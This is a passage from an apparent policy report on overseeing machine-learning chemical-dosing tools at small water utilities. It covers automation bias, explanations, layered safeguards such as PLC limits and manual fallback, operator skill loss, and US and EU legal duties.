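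Water operators may do better than these volunteers because they know the plant, hold a licence and often drink the water it treats. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had reason to hurry. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their real job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

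But an operator with ten hours a week also has reason to hurry, and research has not settled how much that matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results and that its effect may depend on the task. Until someone runs the experiment at a treatment plant, a utility has no sound basis for assuming that its operator will catch or miss most errors.

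### What an explanation adds

Vendors often respond to worries about automation bias by promising explanations of the tool's predictions. A common method, SHAP, calculates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction relative to the average. If a plant's average coagulant dose is 30 milligrams per litre and today's recommendation is 42, SHAP might attribute 10 of the extra 12 to turbidity and 2 to temperature. *Modeling Coagulant Dosage in Water Treatment Plant Using Explainable Deep Learning Model*, by Fouchal, Merabet and colleagues, applies the method to 1,345 daily records from an Algerian plant.

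Such an explanation describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the water. If the turbidity meter is dirty, "10 from turbidity" correctly describes the calculation but gives the operator a false picture of the river. *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues, 2024) tested several explanation methods on a simulated steel furnace, where the real effect of each input was known. The explanations were more correct when the model had captured the process accurately. They are therefore likely to be least reliable when the model is wrong, which is when the operator most needs them.

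Explanations can also persuade people without helping them judge the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 members of the public decide whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. People followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6 percent of cases) than without (69.9 percent). They overruled wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

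In the same experiment, people who saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications overruled wrong advice less often than the others did (35.8 percent against 41.9). The extra display changed people's decisions only when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Three green lights on a water plant's dashboard may likewise make operators less likely to overrule wrong advice, particularly if all three depend on one probe.

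The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), factory workers each inspected 200 product images for defects. All of them saw the AI's quality score, and half also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 percent for those without, and took no longer. Because they were doing a copy of their usual task, the result is more relevant to operators than one from a study about used cars.

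The same team then tested heatmaps with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Their overall accuracy improved, but they overruled only 50.8 percent of the wrong predictions with heatmaps, compared with 57.7 percent without them. A likely reason for the difference from the factory results is that a factory worker can compare the marked spot with a picture of a good product and see whether a part is missing, while a shadow on an X-ray is harder to settle by looking again. Mishra and colleagues cite research that supports this reading, in which people's reliance on advice depended more on whether they could verify it than on whether it was explained.

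An explanation is useful to an operator if it leads to a check. With "Dose raised because turbidity rose from 4 to 20 at 3 a.m.", the operator knows to test the raw water and look at the meter. A bar chart of 30 inputs doesn't show the operator what to check. Buyers should also be careful with evidence that operators like explanations. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review of drug production, reports that explanations made decisions faster and increased trust, but both effects would be harmful when the tool was wrong.

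### Operators make mistakes too

The tool should be compared with the same operator working without it, who also makes mistakes. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* notes that operators choose different doses, which makes the treated water less consistent. A tired operator can misread a jar test or forget to record a sample. Nobody is watching a small plant at two in the morning, and few people would notice if a pump's power use rose slightly each month for a year.

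Support systems can reduce such errors. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in which 32 graduate students, trained to stand in for new nuclear plant operators, made fewer wrong decisions when a system identified abnormal conditions for them. People can also err by overruling a machine that is right. In the used-car experiment, they rejected correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. They were right in 62 to 67 percent of cases, depending on what they saw, but would have been right in 75 percent if they had accepted every recommendation. An operator who knows the river should do better than a stranger guessing the price of a car, though this isn't guaranteed.

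A tool's effect on plant safety depends on which checks the operator stops making after it arrives. Suppose an operator misses 1 problem in 10 and a tool misses 1 in 5 (both figures are invented). If the operator keeps checking as before and their misses are independent, only 1 problem in 50 gets past both. If the operator starts checking only when the tool raises an alarm, at least 1 in 5 gets through, compared with 1 in 10 before the town bought the tool, even if the operator has lost no manual skill.

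A town can test whether its operator still checks the tool's output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes putting errors into an AI system's output to see whether the people using it report them. With an advisory tool, the manager could ask the vendor to display a wrong dose a few times a year, after telling the operator to expect drills but not when. A limit in the programmable logic controller (PLC) would reject the dose if the operator typed it in. An operator who misses an obvious error has probably stopped checking, and the town would learn this without sending badly treated water to its customers.

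## Can an operator override the tool and run the plant without it?

An operator can override a dosing tool if the plant still has a manual switch and fixed rules that work without the vendor. This is harder at night, because someone has to wake up, drive to the plant, find the fault and remember how to set the dose by hand. Until then, only automatic limits protect the water.

Operators may be able to override the tool even when they don't have permission. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on people who supervise automatic equipment, mentions a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

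In Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* (2026), Mike Karl recalls a tank overflow in 2003, less than six months into a first operating job at a small water utility. A homeowner rang one night about a roaring sound at the tank. A level sensor had drifted, so the booster pumps never stopped. Karl had to decide what to do without knowing how long the system could run with the pumps off, or what tank level would keep enough pressure and enough water for fires. The construction documents did not explain the operating levels, and the operations manager was new too.

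### Layers between the tool and the water

Suppose a tool in closed-loop mode mistakenly cuts a plant's chlorine dose from the usual 2 milligrams per litre to 0.2. The water uses up 1.2 milligrams per litre, so no chlorine would be left. The table uses invented limits to show what each layer of control would do.

| Layer | Effect on the wrong command | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory mode | Nothing changes unless the operator enters the dose | The operator may accept a wrong dose that looks reasonable |
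| Upper and lower limits in the PLC | The dose stops at 1.6, which leaves 0.4 | Any wrong dose between the limits gets through |
| Limit on the rate of change | The dose falls by 0.1 an hour, so chlorine takes six hours to reach 0.2 | The error continues if nobody corrects it |
| Hard-wired shut-off | A relay stops the well pump when chlorine falls below 0.2 | A false chlorine reading defeats it, and a long stoppage empties the tank |
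| Manual switch | The operator takes the feed pump off automatic control | Someone has to reach it |
| Local fallback | The PLC doses in proportion to flow, without the internet | Its settings may be out of date |

An engineer can cheaply add upper and lower limits to the existing PLC program. The utility should hold the password that protects them, because if the vendor can change the limits over the connection that carries the doses, one intruder could change both the limits and the doses. A lower limit of 1.6 also caps the tool's chlorine savings at 20 percent. That cap is above the 13 percent saving in chemical costs that RL Core reports at Drayton Valley, so a tight limit need not reduce the savings much.

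A limit on the rate of change gives people time to react, but it also slows the right response when the water changes suddenly. The engineer can let the chlorine dose rise quickly and fall slowly, because a few hours of too little chlorine is usually more dangerous than a few hours of slightly too much.

A hard-wired shut-off stops a pump through its own circuit, without relying on software. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Automatic shutdown would suit the imagined town of 1,500 if the town had a 75,000-gallon tank, because a full tank would supply it for about half a day. A wastewater plant can't simply stop, because sewage keeps arriving.

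The manual switch is often a knob on the pump's panel with hand, off and automatic positions. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Automated monitoring and control systems* requires pumps and chemical feeders under automated control to be capable of independent manual operation. A "manual" button on the vendor's dashboard would not be enough, because it stops working when the dashboard does.

Fallback rules can go out of date without anyone noticing. If the town connects a new well after the tool takes over the dosing, the vendor may retrain the model for the new water while the fallback rule in the PLC is still set for the old water. The operator can check for this by unplugging the vendor's gateway for an hour twice a year and testing the water by hand.

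### A chlorine failure at ten past one

Suppose the imagined town has a closed-loop tool, a low-chlorine alarm and a manual switch, but none of the other layers. The vendor installs an update overnight, and a misplaced decimal point cuts the dose from 2 to 0.2 while a well pump is filling the tank at 200 gallons a minute.

| Time | What happens | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | The chlorine dose falls to 0.2 | A lower limit in the PLC |
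| 1:25 | Chlorine at the plant outlet falls below 0.2, and an automatic dialler rings the operator | An alarm on the feed rate, and a shut-off |
| 1:45 | The operator wakes at the third call | A second person on the call list |
| 2:00 | The operator fails to log in from home and sets out | Remote access that does not depend on the vendor |
| 2:40 | The operator reaches the plant | Someone who lives closer |
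| 3:15 | After testing the water and checking for a blocked feed line, the operator finds the wrong command | A screen that shows the current command and where it came from |
| 3:20 | The operator switches the feed pump to manual and sets its speed | A card listing pump settings |
| 4:20 | Hand samples at the outlet are normal again, but the tank is still low in chlorine | A written plan for treating the tank |

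The plant underdoses 26,000 gallons in 130 minutes. Waking the operator and getting them to the plant takes 75 of those minutes, diagnosis takes 35, and switching to manual takes five. A shut-off at 1:25 would limit the underdosed water to about 3,000 gallons. With a lower limit of 1.6, the outlet would still have 0.4 milligrams per litre, and the operator could deal with the fault in the morning. A timer that restores the PLC's fixed rule when the vendor's messages stop would not help, because the messages keep arriving.

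Correcting the dose does not restore the chlorine in water already in the tank. Suppose the tank held 49,000 gallons with 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre before the failure. Each litre of new water would use up another 1.0 milligram of the chlorine already there. If the tank mixed thoroughly and the town drew nothing overnight, its chlorine would fall to just under 0.2 milligrams per litre. The operator might then have to add chlorine to the tank and take samples around town for the rest of the day.

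Remote control can eliminate most trips to the plant. Falmouth, Massachusetts, opened a highly automated plant in 2017 under a state waiver that lets it run without staff for part of the day. Its water superintendent, Steve Rafferty, says in Rockwell Automation's *New Water Treatment System Boosts Compliance While Saving Millions* that on-call operators used to go in about six times a week. They can now solve about 19 problems in 20 from home, in about five minutes. If problems are as frequent as before, operators now go in about once every three weeks.

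This account of the Falmouth plant comes from Rockwell, which made the plant's controllers. The plant uses conventional automation with duplicate controllers and fault-tolerant servers. Falmouth has about 25,000 permanent residents, and a town of 1,500 might struggle to afford the same equipment.

### What design standards require of unattended plants

Ten American states and Ontario jointly publish design standards for waterworks through the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board. *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), often called the Ten States Standards, includes a policy statement on surface water plants that run automatically with nobody there. Under this policy, staff must be able to operate all the treatment equipment by hand. The plant must shut down on every major alarm and must not restart automatically.

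The statement also requires a certified operator to visit the plant at least once a day. An operator who can control the plant remotely and reach it within a reasonable time must be on standby at all times. Staff must check the control and communication systems every week, and the plant needs enough treated water in storage to supply customers during a shutdown. The standby rule would be especially hard for a town with one operator, who cannot be on call at all hours, all year. A neighbouring utility could share the duty if its operator had the passwords and knew the plant.

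The owner must also plan a demonstration of at least six months with an operator on duty, and deliberately test each critical component. None of the published trials in small plants describes such tests.

States cite different editions of the standards. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* lists a 2022 edition as current, while the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Appendix 5-A* still listed the 2012 edition in March 2024.

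Some states have rules that address the weaknesses in these two night-time failures. At Karl's utility, the high-level alarm appeared on a screen that nobody was watching. When coagulation, filtration or disinfection fails at a surface water plant, the *Reliability* section of the California Code of Regulations requires an alarm to either warn a designated person or shut the plant down. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires some unattended plants to have an alarm for when a chemical feed leaves its desired range. In the imagined town, that alarm could have gone off at 1:10 instead of 1:25.

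A six-month demonstration works best for software that stays the same afterwards. If the vendor updates the model in the seventh month, the plant will then run a version that nobody has tested there. A demonstration from April to September would also miss the winter. For a machine-learning tool, a utility could ask for a year-long demonstration and repeat the most important tests after each major update.

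### Harder tasks and less practice

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and less practice at them. Designers automate what they know how to specify and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. By then the plant is behaving unusually, so the operator needs more skill than on a normal day. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few steps, but one whose skill has faded may overshoot and then overcorrect, so that the chlorine level swings between too high and too low.

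Automation can also hide a developing fault. As a feed pump wears, the controller runs it faster and the chlorine reading stays normal. An operator who switches to manual and uses last year's speed will feed too little chlorine. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, experience that their successors will lack. A utility with one operator could lose that experience through a single retirement.

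Most direct measurements of skill loss after AI use come from medicine, and they conflict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured skill loss directly. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and 22.4 percent in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections, including that patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection.

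A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 percent, which would be almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it.

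In both studies, the doctors still performed the examinations themselves while the AI marked possible growths. An operator with a closed-loop tool no longer sets doses and so could lose more skill, though nobody seems to have measured this at a water plant.

Advisory mode gives the operator more practice if they still work out the dose. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their skill depended less on how often they asked than on how much they still reasoned for themselves. People who ask for help may also be weaker at puzzles to begin with. Even so, an operator loses little by writing down a dose before looking at the recommendation.

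### The cost of drills and manual days

Short refreshers can help people keep skills they rarely use. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour. All of the students repeated the task after another week. Those who had taken a refresher made fewer mistakes, and hands-on practice worked best. An operator may have to remember a procedure for a year, so the benefit after two weeks is only a rough guide.

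Research in the chemical industry, which is closer to water treatment than medicine is, also supports practice. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (*What should I do now?*, 2025) used virtual reality to refresh the emergency skills of 24 trainee technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reported that even a video can help, although less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises.

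A small utility could run the plant manually for two hours each month and for eight hours once a year, and test its alarms for an hour each quarter. In each monthly run, the operator would first fill the tank, so that they could stop the well if the dose went wrong. They would then unplug the vendor's gateway and check that the PLC's fixed rule takes over. Next, they would switch the feed pump to manual, set its speed from a card and test the water several times over the next hour.

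This programme takes 36 hours a year, or 7 percent of the working hours of an operator who works ten hours a week. At the median operator's wage of about $28 an hour, it costs about $1,000 a year before benefits, more than the roughly $590 a year that the imagined town might save on chlorine.

Outside training also costs more in wages than in fees. *Defend Against Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a 2026 bulletin from the Virginia health department's Office of Drinking Water, advertises a three-day course in groundwater calculations for small systems. The course costs $100, or $150 with lodging, but three days' wages come to about $670, and someone else has to look after the plant.

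### Plants that already run unattended

Many small plants already run unattended for most of the day on float switches, timers and simple PLC rules. Regulators accept this where treatment is simple. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* allows automatic start-up at plants that treat only groundwater and protect it from contamination throughout. The Virginia Department of Health's *Classification of Waterworks* (2025) requires no operator at waterworks that the state leaves unclassified, and the Code of Virginia allows approved remote monitoring by a licensed operator to count as attendance. Requiring failure tests and days of manual operation only when a town buys a machine-learning tool may therefore seem unfair.

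The objection is partly right. Karl's tank overflowed under ordinary automation, and every town should test its alarms and shut-offs whether or not it buys a machine-learning tool. But a machine-learning controller can fail in more ways. If a PLC doses in proportion to flow, an engineer can list most of its likely failures in advance, such as a broken flow meter or a blocked pump. A machine-learning controller can set any dose within its limits, for reasons nobody at the plant can trace, and may behave differently after an update.

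The risk from a bad command depends on how tightly the PLC can limit the chlorine dose. Clean well water needs about the same dose every day, so the PLC can keep it between 1.6 and 2.4 mg/L. If the equipment works and the water still uses up 1.2 mg/L, even the worst command would leave between 0.4 and 1.2 mg/L of chlorine in the water. The tool then adds little danger to a plant that already runs unattended.

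A river plant may need three times as much coagulant in a flood as in a calm winter. Dose limits wide enough for both would allow the winter dose during the flood. An engineer can narrow them by programming the PLC to calculate a rough dose from turbidity and reject any command more than, say, a quarter above or below it. The plant could also use this calculation as its fallback. But the calculation may be wrong in unusual water, which is also when the model is least reliable. The plant would then need an operator on site who has recently set doses by hand.

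## What do laws and official guidance require of the utility?

American drinking water law makes a utility responsible for its water even when a vendor's software sets the treatment dose, but it contains almost nothing about how to oversee that software. Guidance that nine government agencies issued in December 2025, a Montana statute, and the European Union's AI Act deal more directly with AI in plants. For a utility with two employees, these three texts create very few duties that are both binding and certain to apply.

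### Who answers for a breach

The Safe Drinking Water Act places its duties on the "supplier of water", meaning any person or organisation that owns or operates a public water system. The supplier has to meet the contaminant limits, take the samples, report to the state and warn customers when something goes wrong. The Act has no exception for a supplier that followed a vendor's advice. A court can impose civil penalties. The Act originally capped these at $25,000 a day, and EPA adjusts the cap for inflation.

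Suppose a hosted tool at a small river plant recommends too little chlorine, the operator accepts the advice, and the chlorine level in the water leaving the plant stays below 0.2 milligrams per litre for five hours. The utility has breached the federal four-hour limit. The utility, not the vendor, must tell the state by the end of the next business day and then notify its customers. The same would apply in closed-loop mode, where the tool sets the dose itself. The utility is also responsible for its paperwork, including any figure that a language model has miscopied.

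The vendor may owe the utility money under their contract, or under state law on negligence or defective products. If the vendor is still in business, that money can reimburse the town for a fine, but the violation stays on the town's record. A company that runs a plant under contract can itself be a supplier under the Act. No court seems to have decided whether a vendor becomes a supplier when its software sets the dose, but the town would remain liable as the owner either way.

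In its 1999 guidelines on operator certification, EPA tells states to certify everyone who makes treatment decisions that affect public health. The operator clearly makes those decisions when a tool runs in advisory mode. In closed-loop mode, the tool may change the dose hundreds of times a day, and the guidelines do not specify whether an operator who only approved its limits has decided each dose. A dated record of who approved the limits, and why, would help the operator answer a state inspector.

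### Federal security duties start above 3,300 people

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency response plan. The assessment must cover "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", which would include a hosted dosing tool and its connection to the plant. The utility must certify to EPA that it has finished each document and review both every five years. Systems serving 3,301 to 49,999 people had to certify their latest assessment by 30 June 2026 and their plan within six months after that.

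By Humphreys's counts, about 40,000 community systems, or 81 percent, serve 3,300 people or fewer and have neither duty. The 2018 Act only directs EPA to offer them guidance and technical help. The Act does not cover wastewater utilities of any size. A 2024 CISA proposal would require water and wastewater utilities above the same cut-off to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

The exemption spares part-time operators lengthy paperwork, but it also means that no federal rule prompts the utilities with the least expertise to list their modems and vendor connections. Braham, Minnesota, whose treatment plant lost a pump in the July 2026 attacks, has about 1,700 people, well below the exemption's population cutoff.

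### What nine agencies recommend

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote the December 2025 guidance with seven partners from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI in operational technology, meaning the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as PLCs and SCADA. The agencies set out four principles:

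1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what data, vendors and equipment it would involve.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and regular checks.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can catch errors and the plant can run without the AI.

The second principle includes advice to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI. A plant that treats clean well water with a nearly constant chlorine dose may need only its PLC, in which case the utility could skip the rest of the guidance.

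If the utility wants the tool, the agencies recommend many demands and precautions. The middle column below shows how two employees might handle the main ones.

| Recommendation | What two employees could do | What they would need help with |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor discloses every AI feature and where the model runs | Ask by email before signing | Reading the list of software components |
| The vendor gives notice if it finds that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly | Give the vendor a number that somebody answers at night | Judging how serious the fault is |
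| The tool can work on site or without constant internet access | Unplug the gateway during the trial | Maintaining a server at the plant |
| The utility controls when AI features are on or off | Learn the switch and practise using it | Adding a switch if there is none |
| The plant returns to non-AI control when performance falls below a set threshold | Write down a rule, such as two hand samples in a row more than 0.3 milligrams per litre from the setpoint | Programming the PLC to do it automatically |
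| Testing starts on equipment that is not in service | Run the tool in advisory mode for a season | Building a test system |
| Somebody audits the tool's security | Ask for the vendor's latest audit | Finding the weak points in that audit |

As the last row shows, the agencies accept proof that the vendor has carried out security audits, which is a useful concession. They also suggest that staff check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, as operators already do when they listen to a pump.

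In much of the rest of the guidance, the agencies assume a larger organisation. They want the chief executive, the chief information security officer, cybersecurity teams and experts in plant equipment, computing and AI to take part in governance. In a two-person utility, the operator and the chair of the board would have to fill all these roles. The named contributors are the oil company BP and five networking and security firms. Some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed.

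The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. A plant that is unstaffed for 16 hours a day can follow this advice and leave a tool in closed-loop mode overnight only if the PLC's limits stop the tool and call the operator. Most small utilities would therefore have to use advisory mode to follow the guidance.

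They take a firmer view of language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants because they can invent plausible but false answers. On this view, field workers in Carlton, Georgia, could use their chatbot to find the right page of the state manual, but not to decide how much chlorine to add.

The document's disclaimer describes every action under it as voluntary, and the agencies cannot fine a town for ignoring it. An insurer might still ask about it, or a lawyer might cite it after an accident as evidence of what a careful utility would have done. The document is most useful in practice before the purchase, when the clerk can send the vendor the first four rows of the table as questions.

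### Montana's risk policy

Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly limits government. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), the governor signed it on 16 April 2025, and it protects a right to own and use computing resources privately for lawful purposes. But one section imposes a duty concerning infrastructure that AI controls. Whether that duty applies to a small water plant depends on several definitions.

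The first condition is easy to meet. The Act's list of critical infrastructure facilities comes from a trespass law, under *Definitions* (2025) in the Montana Code Annotated. The list includes water intakes, water treatment facilities, wastewater treatment plants and pump stations. It sets no minimum size, so a plant that serves 200 people counts.

The second requirement, that the AI be "critical", is harder to assess. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits the term to systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one, but that section does not define the phrase. In ordinary English, a decision about how much disinfectant to put in a town's water is consequential. Colorado's 2024 AI law, however, used the phrase for decisions about individual people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. If Montana's courts adopted that meaning,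 the duty would apply to hardly any infrastructure, which is a good reason for them to read the phrase more broadly.

The vendor of an advisory tool could also argue that recommending a dose is only a preparatory task for an assessment, which the Act exempts. The duty applies only where AI controls a facility "in whole or in part", so the vendor could add that a tool controls nothing if an operator types in every setpoint. Both arguments are weaker if the operator accepts every recommendation. Closed-loop dosing is much more likely to fall under the Act. A chatbot probably does not, because the definition excludes tools that answer questions in natural language and have a policy against unlawful content.

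If the duty applies, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires whoever uses the system to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy is due "after deploying the system", so the tool can be setting doses before the policy exists. The section sets no deadline and does not require the utility to send the policy to anyone. The utility must consider a recognised framework when writing the policy, such as the AI risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator and clerk could probably adapt a template in a day or two.

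Utilities might not need to write a new policy under the Montana act, because "a plan prepared under federal requirements" also counts as compliance. The section does not specify which plan, or whether the plan must mention AI. A utility serving 5,000 people could argue that its federal emergency response plan is enough. One serving 1,500 has no duty to prepare that plan, so it might have to write a new policy. On that reading, the smaller utility would have more to do than the larger one.

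MultiState reports that the original bill required the ability to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", which would have made it more useful to an operator at night. Legislators removed this requirement but kept the policy. The final Act therefore does not require a manual switch, though other rules may.

The Act could also make such rules harder to defend. It applies to permits, tests and conditions that restrict the use of computing resources, a term that covers sensors and software. These restrictions must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If Montana's regulators required a privately owned utility to test a closed-loop tool for six months, the owner might challenge the requirement. Safe drinking water should count as a compelling interest, but the state would have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect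 it.

### Whether a dosing adviser is a "safety component" in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that such components directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for the system to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

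In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, user assistance or automation does not qualify, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts software that saves energy in a factory with software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts the equipment down.

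A chlorine adviser has features of both. The vendor may sell it to save chemicals, and according to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, the provider, usually the vendor, determines the intended purpose. A brochure that promises lower bills therefore suggests a purpose unrelated to safety, while a promise of safer water suggests a safety purpose. But chlorine is added to kill microbes, so whatever the brochure promises, it is hard to argue that advice about the dose serves only purposes unrelated to safety. A bad recommendation can also endanger health if the operator follows it.

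The main argument against classifying the tool as high-risk is that advice does no harm by itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would exclude tools that are merely supportive, informational or aimed at optimisation. Whether a backup could prevent the harm would also matter, so a PLC that rejects dangerous doses would help the vendor's case. But adding a human check is not enough to take a tool out of the high-risk class. The Commission published this draft in May, before the EU adopted the new definition, and the final version may differ.

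The Commission's examples do not include a dosing tool. AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists two water systems as high-risk, a pressure sensor and a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. The second suggests that contamination counts as well as burst pipes. Yet the same page excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid, even though its errors could affect the supply, because the link to harm is not direct enough. The likely results for the tools a small utility might buy are:

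| Tool | Likely class under the draft, if the utility is a "critical entity" |
|---|---|
| AI that stops the supply when it detects contamination | High-risk, because its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Closed-loop chlorine dosing | Probably high-risk, because a fault could directly endanger health |
| Chlorine or coagulant adviser | Unclear, and more likely to escape if the PLC limits the dose |
| Pipe-break forecasts for next year's budget | Probably not, by analogy with an excluded tool for gas pipelines |
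| Pump scheduling to save electricity | Probably not, if separate controls protect pressure and tank levels |

The condition in the table's heading may matter more than any of its rows. Under the Commission's draft, a tool is high-risk only if the national government has identified the utility using it as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system is not in this category at a utility without that status. A village waterworks with two employees is unlikely to have it, although a government might designate one that supplies something important.

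A court could disagree with the Commission. The directive defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, and it lists drinking water supply as one. By that wording, a village's only treatment plant might qualify without any designation. Until the question is settled, a small utility can ask the vendor in writing whether it has classified the tool as high-risk. If the vendor also sells to large cities, it may have to meet the high-risk rules anyway, and the village would get the same documentation.

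### The duties of a European utility with two employees

If the tool is high-risk, Article 26 of the AI Act imposes duties on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. VDE, a German engineering association, notes in its overview that a deployer can be a public authority. The utility must follow the vendor's instructions and make sure any input data it controls are relevant. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, it must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

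In a utility with two employees, this means the operator must understand the tool and have the board's permission to switch it off. Someone else must be able to do the same when the operator is ill, but a clerk with half a day's training may not be competent to judge a chlorine dose. The Act does not specify how many hours oversight should take. "Support" might include paid time, but a utility could send its operator on a course and still leave too little time for checking.

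The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must monitor the tool and report serious incidents. If using the tool may put health at risk, they must suspend it and tell the vendor and the authorities. A waterworks can suspend the tool only if it has another way to dose its water, so the Act indirectly requires the working fallback that Montana's legislators removed from their bill.

These rules apply from 2 December 2027, after a delay of 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that tools already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as one of these modifications. Even unmodified tools must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which could include a town-owned waterworks. The new exclusion for optimisation tools may start eight months after the duties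 do, since Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives its start date as 2 August 2028.

Vendors may not be ready either. The EU presumes that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act if it meets certain official technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A small utility that asks a vendor for proof of compliance may therefore get little more than the vendor's own assessment.

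The 2026 amendment mainly eases requirements for smaller companies that make AI, which can submit simpler technical documents and run a quality system in proportion to their size. It does not excuse small deployers from Article 26. A town-owned waterworks might not even count as a small enterprise, because the EU's usual definition generally excludes bodies under public control.

Every deployer must now take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", their understanding of the tools they use, whether or not those tools are high-risk. The EU softened this duty in 2026, so the utility no longer has to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. For two employees, an afternoon with the vendor covering what the tool does, when it fails and how to turn it off would probably be enough.

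## Who can check a vendor's tool when the utility cannot?

Small US utilities can get free help with violations, treatment problems and loan applications, but no public programme seems to offer them an independent test of a machine-learning tool. Most people who could run such a test work for universities, engineering firms or large utilities, and some of them sell their own tools. A small utility will probably need two helpers, one who knows small plants and one who can analyse data and has no stake in the sale.

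### Where a town can ask

| Source of help | What it does now | Skill with AI | Who pays | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Enforces the rules and supports struggling systems | No sign of specialists | State and federal governments | May later have to penalise the utility |
| Rural water association or circuit rider | Visits plants and solves everyday problems | Little so far | Federal agencies, members and sponsors | Some associations have vendors as partners |
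| University | Research and training | Often strong | Research grants, sometimes the utility | Researchers may own the company that sells the tool |
| Engineering consultant | Designs plants and sometimes runs them | Strong at some large firms | The utility or a grant | May sell a rival tool or more consulting |
| Large neighbouring utility | Runs its own plant and may own a similar tool | Varies | Its own customers, or a fee | May want to defend its own purchase |
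| Regional partnership | Shares purchasing, staff or management | Only what its members have or hire | Its members | The largest member may set the terms |
| Consolidation | Replaces the small utility | Whatever the new owner has | Customers, often with a state loan | The new owner gains customers |

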